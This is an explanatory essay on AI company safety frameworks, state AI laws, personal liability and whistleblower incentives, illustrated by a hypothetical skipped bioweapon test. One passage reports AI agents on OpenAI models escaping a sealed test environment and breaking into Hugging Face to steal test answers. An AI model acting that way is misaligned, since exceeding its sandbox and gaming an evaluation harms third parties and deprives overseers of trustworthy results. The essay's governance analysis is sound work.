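# Personal responsibility for AI safety inside AI companies, and whistleblowing as a check on it

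## Who is answerable for safety in an AI company, and what counts as whistleblowing

Companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to test those models for dangerous abilities and to hold back or restrict any that are too risky. Some of these promises are now legally binding, but people outside the companies can rarely tell whether they are kept. One proposed remedy is to make specific people in the company, from the chief executive to individual programmers, personally answerable for keeping the promises, which would give them a reason to comply. Another is to protect or reward whistleblowers, the insiders who report a breach, so that breaches are more likely to be discovered.

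### Promises, frameworks and legal duties

A company's safety principles are what it has promised, or is legally required, to do to keep its AI systems from causing serious harm. They began as voluntary promises, and Anthropic (2026) still calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework". In the first version, the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. A company can rewrite a voluntary promise, and Anthropic substantially rewrote this policy in February 2026.

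Such a document is usually called a safety framework. It is a published account of which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California made these frameworks a legal requirement with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the statute's text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Each company chooses most of the rules in its framework but must then follow them, and a violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. New York and Illinois have passed similar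 laws.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy SB 53, covers four kinds of risk: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. OpenAI defines tiers of increasing danger for all of these except manipulation, where its approach "remains exploratory". Before release, staff evaluate whether a model has reached a new tier, and if the remaining risk is too high, the company does not deploy it without further safeguards. Some of the commitments are worded so loosely that a breach would be hard to prove. For example, OpenAI estimates risks by tier "where appropriate and practicable", and it "may" consult outside experts.

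Such disputes have already begun. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing models without publishing the tiers, and OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). In a dispute over another model in February 2026, OpenAI blamed ambiguous language in an older framework (Nolan, 2026).

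### What outsiders cannot see

The Midas Project could make its accusation because anyone can read a model's public documentation and notice what is missing. Outsiders would have found it much harder to catch a published tier that wasn't based on a proper test.

Major AI developers disclosed limited information about risks and safety measures in 2024. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert study that preceded California's SB 53, cites an index that scored 14 of them that year on how much they made public. The average score was 47% for risks and 31% for the measures taken against them. These scores predate the law, and they measure how much a company discloses, not whether the disclosures are true.

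Outside evaluators, who test a model independently of its developer, fill part of the gap, but they depend on the company for access. Bommasani and colleagues note that terms of service often prohibit independent safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. When a company invites evaluators in, readers of their results need to know how long the evaluators had, how deep their access was, who paid them and what their contract stops them from disclosing.

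Much of the risk also arises before release. Developers use their newest models internally to write code, generate training data and test other models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) argues that this use faces little external oversight. It lists information developers should disclose, such as how long the models run without a human steering them and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Companies have reasons to withhold this information. A rival could learn how they work, and an attacker could learn how to get around the safeguards. Admitting to light supervision could also bring in regulators, but the public has no reason to accept that as grounds for secrecy.

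SB 53 narrows this gap more for the state than for the public. Large developers must write their own summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use and send them to California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. In published documents, a company may black out trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows and keep the full text for five years.

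An incident in July 2026 showed how much these rules can leave out. During an internal test of hacking ability, AI agents running on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped a sealed computing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, reviewed the reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the incident. Three of the four reportable categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, and the fourth requires that a model deceive its developer in a way that demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A California official later told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Hugging Face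 announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed its own part five days later. If the agents had escaped without breaking into anyone else's systems, the public would have learned of it only if OpenAI or someone who worked there had disclosed it.

Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, treats trade secrecy as a central obstacle to holding the makers of algorithms accountable, and whistleblowing as a way to counter it. She writes about discrimination by algorithms, but her reasoning also applies to AI safety, because when the law lets a company keep its workings private, the people who can check its conduct are mostly its employees. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, from the news outlet Transformer, calls whistleblowing "likely the only way" to learn whether companies apply their voluntary standards. That is too strong as a general rule, since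 evaluators and victims sometimes find things out, but it is close to right for a test that never took place.

### A skipped test, and the people around it

Suppose a company has promised in its framework to test, before each release, whether the new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The test takes three weeks, but the chief executive has announced a launch date ten days away. The head of safety recommends a delay, and the chief executive keeps the date. A research manager moves the testers to other work. A programmer deletes the test from the checks the release software requires. A contractor who was going to grade the model's answers hears that the job is cancelled, and an outside evaluator never gets access. The directors see a slide with the words "safety evaluation complete". The company releases the model on time, and perhaps no harm results.

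Companies divide up the work differently, but the spread of knowledge and power usually looks something like this:

| Role | What they are likely to know | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | What management tells them | Whether to ask questions, demand evidence or replace the chief executive |
| Chief executive | The launch date and the safety advice, in summary | Whether and when to release |
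| Head of safety | Which tests the framework calls for and which ones staff finished | What to recommend; a veto only if the company grants one |
| Research managers | What their teams ran, and what they dropped | Who works on what, and in which order |
| Programmers and researchers | Code, logs and raw results for their own part; often not the reasons for a change | How to do the task, and whether to object or refuse |
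| Contractors | Their own assignment, seldom the framework | Whether to take the work |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever the company lets them examine | What to conclude, and what to publish if the contract allows |

The people closest to the missing test lack the power to stop the launch, which rests with people who rely on summaries. OpenAI's formal structure has the same split. Under its older safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The newer framework's section on responsibility assigns compliance with the California law to one legal entity, OpenAI OpCo LLC, and compliance with the European code to another, OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose directors oversee risk there. The document lists the head of preparedness and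 the chief compliance officer among the people who may propose changes to it. Anthropic committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer.

### Four senses of "responsible"

To ask who was responsible for the skipped test is to ask several things at once, and the answers come apart.

People are causally responsible for a result if their conduct helped bring it about. The chief executive, the manager and the programmer all contributed. But if the programmer had refused, a colleague could have deleted the same line in a minute, so the refusal might have changed nothing. When many people each contribute a little, it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the whole, which ethicists call the problem of many hands.

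Moral responsibility concerns blame, which depends on what a person knew or should have found out, and on how free they were to act otherwise. A programmer who believed that another team had taken over the test deserves little blame, even though they helped cause the breach. A director who accepted one line on a slide may deserve more blame than the programmer, despite contributing less to the breach. The head of safety, who objected and then said nothing further, is harder to judge.

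A company or a legislature can set up accountability in advance by naming a person who must explain a decision and can suffer consequences for it, whether or not anyone has settled who is to blame. Suppose the company had made the head of safety accountable for the test. She would then have to answer for a decision that she opposed and could not block. Making someone accountable in this way creates a scapegoat unless the post also carries the power to stop a release.

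Legal liability is accountability that a court or regulator can enforce. It is personal when an individual can face a fine, a lawsuit, a ban from a post or prison. SB 53 places the duty to follow the framework on the "large frontier developer", which in practice means the company. So the company could face a penalty for the skipped test while every person in the story kept their salary and bonus.

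### What whistleblowing is

*Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 article by the management scholars Near and Miceli, gives the standard definition of whistleblowing. Whistleblowing occurs when current or former members of an organisation disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to someone who may be able to do something about them.

A whistleblower, in Near and Miceli's sense, lacks the authority to stop the practice being reported. The chief executive therefore cannot blow the whistle on the skipped test, because he could order it to be run, but an overruled head of safety can. Reporting still counts as whistleblowing when it is part of the person's job, as it is for an internal auditor. Near and Miceli include people whose actions the organisation controls, which seems to cover the contractor, but it is unclear whether it covers the independent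 evaluator.

A whistleblower can report to someone inside or outside the company. Some earlier scholars used the word only for people who went public, but Near and Miceli preferred to include internal reports, partly because nobody had yet studied whether the two differed. A programmer who takes the matter to the board's safety committee is reporting internally, and one who writes to California's attorney general is reporting externally. Often the same person does both in turn. The Transformer article's writer, who has long experience with whistleblowers, found that almost all of them had tried an official channel before they approached the press, though journalists seldom meet people whose internal complaints worked.

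An employee can dissent without being a whistleblower. A researcher who argues in a meeting that the weapons test should last five weeks instead of three is disagreeing with a decision the company is entitled to make. Near and Miceli do not count it as whistleblowing when an employee suggests improvements to practices they merely dislike. The researcher would be a whistleblower if they told the board that the promised test never ran.

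Leaking means sharing confidential information outside the company without permission, whatever it concerns. An employee who tells a reporter a launch date has leaked but hasn't exposed any wrongdoing. Giving the reporter an email that orders staff to drop a safety test is both leaking and whistleblowing, though the company will probably prefer to discuss it as a leak.

A public resignation may or may not count as whistleblowing. When the safety researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he accused it of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. This was serious criticism from someone well placed to make it, but it described the company's priorities, and a regulator could not have investigated it as it could a dated account of a skipped test. A general warning, such as that advanced AI may one day escape human control, is even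 further from whistleblowing, because it need not concern anything the speaker's employer does.

Legal protection often depends on how whistleblowing is defined, and the law tends to define it more narrowly than Near and Miceli did. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues found that many existing protections centre on violations of law. Their example of conduct that might be risky but legal was almost exactly the case of the skipped test, a release that ignores the company's own safety policy. SB 53 has since made such a release potentially unlawful for the largest developers. Companies below the revenue threshold have no such duty to follow a framework, and the duty does not cover dangers that the framework leaves out. A large company might also amend its framework first. The statute gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so on a plain reading it could drop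 the test, launch, and announce the change afterwards.

An employee may therefore know of something dangerous without being able to name a rule that anyone has broken. For AI, it makes sense to count disclosing a serious danger as whistleblowing, as well as disclosing wrongdoing, and Bommasani and colleagues suggest that legislators consider protecting good-faith reports of both. This wider definition makes it harder to distinguish whistleblowing from other complaints, because an employee can be sincere but mistaken about a danger, and an employer can call almost any critic disgruntled.

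In the story of the test, personal accountability and whistleblowing depend on each other. A rule that the chief executive must answer for skipped tests has little force if the only record is a slide that reads "complete". A report from the programmer achieves little if the company pays a fine and nobody has to explain the decision. But personal accountability can also discourage whistleblowing. The programmer who deleted the check is the best witness to what happened, but has a strong reason to keep quiet if programmers can also be held liable.

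## Theory: why personal responsibility might make a company comply

Economists who study law enforcement start from a comparison. A person who is thinking of breaking a rule weighs the gain against the penalty, and discounts the penalty by the chance of getting away with it. The threat of punishment deters the breach when

detection probability × penalty > gain

The idea goes back to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, credit the economist Gary Becker with formalizing it in 1968. Becker also treated the probability of detection as something a government can choose through how much it spends on finding offenders. If the authorities caught everyone, the ideal fine would equal the harm done, provided the offender could pay it. When they catch only some offenders, the fine has to equal the harm divided by the probability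 of detection. A $10 million harm that is detected one time in four therefore calls for a fine of $40 million.

People also act out of conscience, loyalty and habit, and few work out probabilities. The comparison is still useful for checking a set of rules. If a breach would bring a net gain even when discovery is certain, the rules depend on somebody's conscience to prevent it.

### What the company stands to lose, and what the manager does

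In the example of the skipped weapons test, suppose that launching on time is worth $50 million to the company and that the largest fine is $1 million, the most that California's SB 53 allows for a violation. (The other amounts are invented.) The company would come out $49 million ahead even if the regulator were certain to find out, so the fine would not deter it. If the regulator discovered half of all breaches, the fine would have to exceed $100 million to deter the company.

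A company whose violation is exposed can lose business as well as pay a fine. If the lost business were worth $199 million, the total loss would be $200 million, and a detection probability above 25% would be enough to make the company comply. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, would count such market losses when setting the fine. But customers punish a company most readily when it cheats them. The people at risk from a biological weapon mostly have no dealings with the company, and a buyer who wanted the model early may not ask how the company released it so soon.

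Suppose the research manager who moved the testers to other work would gain $2 million in bonus and shares by launching on time, but would lose $10 million in fines, forfeited shares and future earnings if held responsible for the breach. A chance of detection above 20% would deter the manager.

| Detection probability | Company's expected fine (gain: $50 million) | Manager's expected loss (gain: $2 million) |
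|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| 20% | $200,000 | $2 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $5 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $10 million |

The manager receives only a small share of what the company gains but would bear all of the personal penalty, so a threat that is trivial to the company can frighten the manager. But Arlen and Kraakman point out that managers whose pay follows short-run profits may break rules even when the company would be better off following them, because they expect to have retired or changed jobs by the time anyone finds out. The threat of dismissal also does little to deter managers who will lose their jobs if they don't break the rule. A chief executive whose board is impatient about a rival's launch may be in roughly that position.

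The manager is also less likely to be penalised than the company. A regulator that discovers the test never ran must still establish who dropped it before it can penalise the manager. If the chance of discovery is 50%, and the chance of then tracing the decision to the manager is 30%, the manager faces a 15% risk of being penalised. That is below the 20% threshold, so the manager drops the test.

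### The economic case for penalising people as well as companies

A government could fine the company heavily instead of punishing individuals, and trust it to discipline its own staff. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, explain why this can fail even when the company pays for all the harm it causes. An employer can dismiss an employee or withhold pay, but those sanctions may be tiny compared with the harm the employee can do.

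In one numerical example, an accident would cause $500,000 of harm. Taking care costs the employee the equivalent of $2,000 and lowers the probability of an accident from 4% to 1%. Care is worthwhile because it avoids $15,000 of expected harm. But the worst the firm can do after an accident is withhold the employee's wage of about $32,000. Reducing the chance of that loss by three percentage points is worth less than $1,000 to the employee, so the employee doesn't take care. If the state adds a fine of $100,000, the employee has about $133,000 at stake. The same reduction is then worth about $4,000, so the employee takes care.

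The firm also benefits. It pays slightly higher wages to compensate employees for the risk of the fine, but it pays for far fewer accidents, and its cost per unit falls from $50,000 to $38,000. The cost falls to $37,000 if the state subtracts the employee's fine from what the firm owes, which Polinsky and Shavell recommend so that the firm doesn't pay for more than the harm.

They think employees can often cause far more damage than they could pay for. A supertanker captain can cause hundreds of millions of dollars of damage but own only a tiny fraction of that. For such cases they consider prison, which can deter people who could never pay the fine. They would punish an employee only for falling below a set standard of care, but would make the company pay whether or not the employee met it. Employees have a strong incentive to meet the standard because doing so spares them punishment, and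 if they all meet it, society doesn't bear the cost of imprisoning anyone.

Arlen and Kraakman ask the opposite question of why anyone would penalise companies. If every wrongdoer were rational and rich enough to pay, the law could deal with individuals and mostly ignore their employers. But wrongdoers often can't pay, catching and punishing them is expensive for the state, and some people respond poorly to remote threats. The company can often identify the culprit much more cheaply than the government can, and liability gives it a reason to do so.

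Coffee (2022) also wants both kinds of penalty but is more pessimistic about each. He argues that companies absorb fines as a cost of doing business, and that prosecutors struggle to identify and convict senior executives, who would respond to the threat of conviction if it were real. He concludes that dropping corporate liability and relying on individual prosecutions would be even more costly.

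This reasoning does not fully fit an AI company. In the 1993 model, the firm pays for all the harm, so it wants its employees to be careful but cannot deter carelessness on its own. The company that skipped its test pays at most $1 million and wants to launch. A personal penalty would instead have to give someone inside the company a reason to refuse an instruction. It is less clear that a penalty can do this, because the company has $50 million it can use to change that person's mind.

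### How a company can undo a personal penalty

The company's simplest method is to pay the manager. If the chance of detection is 50%, the manager expects to lose $5 million and gain $2 million, and so refuses to drop the test. If the company offers another $4 million, or promises to reimburse enough of any fine, the manager accepts, and the company is still more than $40 million ahead.

Polinsky and Shavell would let employers cover their employees' penalties, as long as the employee's liability and the company's add up to the full harm. The company would then pay for all the harm it encouraged. Arlen and Kraakman likewise expect that a company bearing the full cost of deliberate wrongs would not compensate employees for them, because it would have nothing to gain. Neither argument holds when the fine for a breach that could contribute to a catastrophe is capped at $1 million, because the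 company would not bear the full harm. Legislators relying on personal penalties would have to forbid reimbursement or use penalties that money can't easily make up for, such as prison or a ban from the industry. Even then, the company could offer a higher salary in advance to anyone willing to take the risk.

Personal penalties can also make people too careful. Polinsky and Shavell warn that when courts make mistakes, employees may exceed the required standard or avoid worthwhile activities to reduce the risk of being wrongly found at fault. A head of safety who can't predict how a judge will read "appropriate" has reason to order five weeks of testing when three would be enough, and to delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones. Some excess caution may be justified given what an untested model might do, but not if the extra work goes into whatever looks best in court.

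A more damaging response is to stop looking for breaches. Arlen and Kraakman describe "perverse effects" of making a company pay for every breach regardless of its efforts. Monitoring discourages some breaches, but it also uncovers others for which the company must then pay. Suppose a company commits ten breaches a year and the authorities discover 10% of them, so it expects one fine. An internal monitoring programme prevents two of the ten but raises the discovery rate for the rest to 60%. The company now expects almost five fines, so monitoring has left it worse off. Hamdani and Klement (2008), two legal scholars, find that harsh penalties on a whole professional firm might similarly discourage it from monitoring for misconduct.

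The same logic applies to a manager who faces personal liability. A memo recording the decision to drop the test is evidence against the manager who wrote it, so the manager is safer making the decision by phone. If a director's guilt depends on what the director knew, vague slides give the director some protection.

Arlen and Kraakman's remedy for companies is to set a high penalty and reduce it for those that monitor, investigate and report their own breaches, though these companies would still pay the harm divided by the probability of detection. This requires courts to recognise an honest compliance programme. *Organizational Misconduct*, an article on liability rules of this type, argues that courts and agencies lack the information to do so, and that companies therefore build largely cosmetic programmes. The slide that read "safety evaluation complete" could be part of such a programme.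 For individuals, a rule could make failing to keep a record a breach in itself, so that managers would be no safer for writing nothing down.

### Many hands and moral crumple zones

The 30% chance of tracing the decision to the manager stands for the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Writing about government decisions, Thompson preferred to ask of each person whether they had contributed to the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. He rejected blaming whoever is at the top regardless of what that person knew or could have done. He also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, which tends to leave no individual answerable. In his view, the programmer who deleted the check can't escape blame merely by saying that a colleague would have done it.

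Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, described the same problem in software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Her main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s. The causes included faulty code, the removal of hardware safeguards and poor testing, and no single person was behind them all. She identified three further barriers to accountability in computing: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software makers claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them.

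When responsibility is spread across many people, blame may still fall on one person, often the wrong one. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this and developed it in a 2019 article, *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame, despite having had little control over what happened, and so protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a misleading indicator light contributed to the 1979 accident, and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

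Elish wrote about people working with machines, but her idea extends easily to people working under managers. The programmer's name is on the change that removed the test, while the only record of the chief executive's decision may be a launch date in a calendar. AI coding tools make the programmer's position worse. If an AI agent deleted the test and the programmer approved the change among two hundred others that day, the log would still show that a human approved it.

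When many people share responsibility, a penalty is less likely to reach the right person, which makes the deterrence condition harder to meet. Polinsky and Shavell note that individual responsibility is hard to establish when employees work in teams, and that the penalty must then rise to make up for the chance of escaping it. If the manager's risk of being penalized were 15%, the penalty would have to exceed $13.3 million instead of $10 million. Penalties raised this way are soon more than the person owns, and they don't help the programmer who is wrongly blamed.

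A better solution is to assign responsibility in advance. Before any test begins, the company names one person who must sign off on the release, gives that person the power to refuse, and records what evidence they must see before signing. If it turns out that the test was never run, the regulator doesn't have to reconstruct who decided what. Once the breach is discovered, the chance of tracing it to the signatory approaches 100%, so with a 50% chance of discovery, a $10 million penalty becomes an expected loss of about $5 million. The signatory also can't plead ignorance, because their job was to find out whether the test had been run.

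If the signatory is too junior to refuse in practice, the company has deliberately created a crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for decisions they couldn't stop. Arlen and Kraakman suggest a partial safeguard in their discussion of internal gates, such as rules that require several managers to take part in a sensitive decision. Requiring signatures from both the head of safety and the chief executive would make it harder to push the blame downwards, though requiring twenty signatures would bring back the problem of many hands.

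Nissenbaum offered other responses that don't depend on finding a culprit. She called for clear standards of care in software that anyone could use to judge a person's work, and for making producers pay for the harm their software causes whether or not they were at fault. The second leaves individual blame unresolved, but it would give the company a reason to clarify its chain of command.

### Why detection depends on insiders

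All these schemes need someone to discover the breach, and Katyal argues that trade secrecy makes this hard for outsiders. Courts have often refused to let even criminal defendants examine the software used against them. The people affected may not know there is anything to examine. When the American Civil Liberties Union accused Facebook in 2018 of letting employers show job advertisements only to men, it had trouble identifying plaintiffs because women could not notice advertisements they were never shown.

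Katyal also saw little willingness among legislators to force companies to be more transparent, so she looked for checks within industry: codes of conduct, published assessments of a system's likely effects on people, and protection for whistleblowers. She cites the whistleblower Christopher Wylie, who risked a lawsuit for breaking his non-disclosure agreements when he described how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles.

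The part of her argument that rests on legislative inaction is weaker now that several American states have passed AI safety laws. The rest applies more strongly to safety testing than to algorithmic discrimination, her own subject. Researchers can sometimes expose a discriminatory algorithm by comparing how it treats different groups. A skipped safety test leaves no such pattern in the model's behaviour, and no victim can sue until something goes wrong.

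### Whether an employee reports

The detection probability therefore depends heavily on what employees decide to do. On the simplest account, an employee reports when

moral motive + expected reward > expected retaliation

The moral motive is the amount of money the employee would give up to have the problem fixed. The expected reward is the amount offered multiplied by the chance that the report succeeds, and expected retaliation is the possible loss multiplied by the chance of suffering it.

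Suppose the programmer holds $2 million in company shares and has a 60% chance of losing them after a report, an expected loss of $1.2 million. Suppose also that the state offers 30% of any fine, the top of the range that the American securities regulator, the SEC, pays. The award from a $1 million fine would be $300,000, so the programmer would be $900,000 worse off on average, even if the report were certain to succeed. Only someone who valued putting things right at more than that would come forward. If half of all reports fail, the average net loss grows to $1.05 million.

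Legal protection can close this gap without a larger fine. If the law cut the chance of losing the shares from 60% to 15%, the expected loss would fall to $300,000, and a guaranteed reward would just cover it. Without that protection, the fine would have to be $4 million for the reward to cover the expected loss, or $8 million if half of all reports fail.

Other risks of reporting belong on the right-hand side too. Employees who own shares lose money when a scandal lowers the price, even if nobody retaliates. The programmer who deleted the check could be punished for it, and that risk could outweigh everything else unless the law offers leniency to participants who report.

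Dividing work among many people makes blame hard to assign, but it also makes a breach harder to keep secret. If ten people know that the test never ran, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is 40%, twice the chance needed to deter the manager. The real chance may be lower, because employees don't decide independently and each may wait for someone else to speak. A manager who understands the risk will also tell fewer people.

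### How large a reward should be

In their 2005 survey, Polinsky and Shavell doubt that a state could rely on rewards to the general public, partly because too many people would waste effort hunting for violations. The objection is weaker for insiders, who usually already know about the violations. Givati's *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016) starts from that fact. Investigators use up resources, while a reward only transfers money, so paying insiders can be the cheaper way to learn the truth.

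In Givati's model, an employer decides whether to break the law, and an employee decides whether to report. The employee suffers personally for reporting, and can also make a false report that has some chance of succeeding. At first, the more the employee would suffer, the larger the best reward, because otherwise nobody would report and the employer would have nothing to fear. Beyond some point the best reward drops to zero, and society does better to tolerate the violation than to induce people to expose it and suffer so much for doing so. This conclusion is hard to accept for a breach that might contribute to thousands of deaths. When the harm is that large, rewards presumably remain worthwhile even if the employee would suffer much more for reporting.

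False reports produce the same rise and fall. They weaken deterrence only when they succeed, since a company that gets punished whether or not it complies has less reason to comply. What matters to the manager is the difference that obeying the rule makes:

(chance of a penalty after a breach − chance of a penalty without one) × penalty > gain

If the chance of a $10 million penalty is 30% after a breach and 5% without a breach, complying lowers the expected penalty by $2.5 million, which is more than the manager's $2 million gain from dropping the test. If false reports raise the chance of a penalty without a breach to 15%, complying lowers the expected penalty by only $1.5 million, and the manager drops the test. Givati finds that a larger reward for whistleblowers can offset a modest risk of false reports by encouraging more true ones, but when the risk is high, the reward needed would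 attract too many false reports.

Receiving many false reports barely changes the sum if investigators correctly dismiss them, though it takes time they could have spent on true ones. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo argue in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* that where retaliation is severe, the state needs both larger rewards and tougher penalties for fraudulent reports, and that such programmes are workable only where courts are accurate. This is a worry for AI safety, because a judge may struggle to tell a fabricated danger from one that experts honestly dispute.

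In a later article, *Of Snitches and Riches*, Givati (2017) argues that rewards should be higher where the violator's gain is large compared with the penalty, because deterrence then requires a higher chance of exposure. Rewards should also be higher for people with more to lose. His example is a young employee at a start-up, whose whole career is at risk, compared with someone about to retire from a car manufacturer.

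According to Beri and Baker's *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026), an AI developer can gain a great deal by breaking a rule that slows it down, and an employee who reports it may sacrifice a very well-paid career in a small industry where people know one another. Beri and Baker knew of only one other paper devoted to whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical than their own.

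They also limit the reward to less than the sanction. If a $1 million fine earned a $1.5 million reward, an employer and an employee could agree to break the law, report it, pay the fine, and split the remaining $500,000.

A large reward can also delay reporting until it is too late to prevent harm. *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (Iwasaki, 2025) models an employee who can either object internally before a crime or report it externally afterwards. As the external reward grows, internal reporting first becomes more common and then falls to zero. A moderate reward plausibly helps because it gives the employer a reason to take an internal warning seriously. Iwasaki explains that if the reward is too large, most employees would lose too much by speaking up early, because they get no reward if the crime never happens. A programmer hoping for a large payment would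 therefore do better financially by waiting to report an untested model until it was on sale.

How people respond to whistleblower policy depends on why they report. *An economic model of whistle-blower policy* (Heyes and Kapur, 2009) compares three motives: easing one's conscience, improving the outcome for society, and making the employer pay. Someone who wants to ease their conscience may report regardless of what the regulator does next. Someone who cares about the outcome might stay silent if the penalty would destroy a company they believe does more good than harm. Someone with a grudge may be most eager to report when the penalty is heaviest, even if the breach is minor. The best policy therefore depends on the motive, but Heyes and Kapur find that it generally involves neither the largest possible penalties nor routinely pursuing every complaint, even when pursuing complaints costs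 nothing.

Better reporting multiplies the expected penalty, but it still can't make up for a penalty that is too small. Suppose rewards and protection for whistleblowers raise the chance of detecting the skipped test from 5% to 50%, and the company has named the manager as responsible in advance. The manager's expected loss rises from $500,000 to $5 million, well above the manager's $2 million gain. The company's expected fine rises from $50,000 to $500,000, which is only 1% of the company's gain.

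A low cap on fines also keeps the reward too small. If conscience played no part, the reward would have to exceed $1.2 million to cover the programmer's expected loss, but it must stay below the $1 million fine to prevent collusion. With a fine of $150 million, a reward of 10% would pay the programmer $15 million, and the company would have reason to run the test once the chance of exposure passed one in three.

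## What laws, company frameworks and professional codes require of leaders and programmers

California's and New York's AI safety laws both put their safety duties on the company, let the company decide who does the work, and fine only the company if nobody does it. Neither law would impose any of the $10 million personal loss assumed in the calculation that deterred the research manager.

### State laws that bind the company

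*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains the main duties of California's SB 53, requires a large developer's framework to cover ten subjects. One is the "internal governance practices" that will make sure the company carries out the rest. Another is how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to release a model. The section does not require an officer in charge or a signature on the decision, so a company could comply by giving one executive a veto or by describing a weekly meeting.

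The company must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Kodama and Chen list these deadlines in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for AI company staff published by the model-testing organisation METR.

A skipped test isn't an incident in this sense, but it could still involve more than one violation. The company would have broken its own framework. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results with each new model, so it would have to either visibly omit the weapons test or imply that the test took place. Implying that would probably violate a separate ban on materially false or misleading statements, which excuses only statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

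The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Three violations would cost the company at most $3 million in penalties, compared with the $50 million it gained by launching on time.

California's legislators removed mandatory independent audits from the bill and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

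New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. A company must also file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The only individuals it has to list are large owners and three contacts, who are responsible for receiving the regulator's inquiries but not for releases.

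An earlier New York State Senate version of the RAISE Act required each developer's safety protocol to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance". It also required an outside auditor to assess every year whether the company had given those people real power. The final law contains neither requirement. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The earlier version did not make the designated personnel personally liable, since the company would still have paid the fines, but it would have let an investigator know whom to question first.

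Congress may replace both laws. Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September 2026 that would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks and let the government block a release. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so outsiders could not tell whether the duty would apply to individuals.

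### A European code that divides up the responsibility

The European Union comes closer to placing responsibility on particular people. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how a developer can comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, so it must demonstrate compliance another way.

Signatories must define who is responsible for "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Code offers a model allocation, and regulators presume that a company following it has met this requirement:

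- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages the risk.
- Executives who run research or product development own the risk that their work creates.
- At least one executive who does not run that work, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the process, including the risk assessments.
- Someone such as a head of internal audit checks that the whole arrangement works.

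In the case of the skipped test, separating the two kinds of executive would make someone with no launch date to meet responsible for knowing whether the test had run. Kodama and Chen add that signatories must give risk staff appropriate resources and keep them independent, and that the Code recommends giving people who evaluate a model at least twenty business days of access. A company that moved its testers to other work ten days before a launch would struggle to defend that decision.

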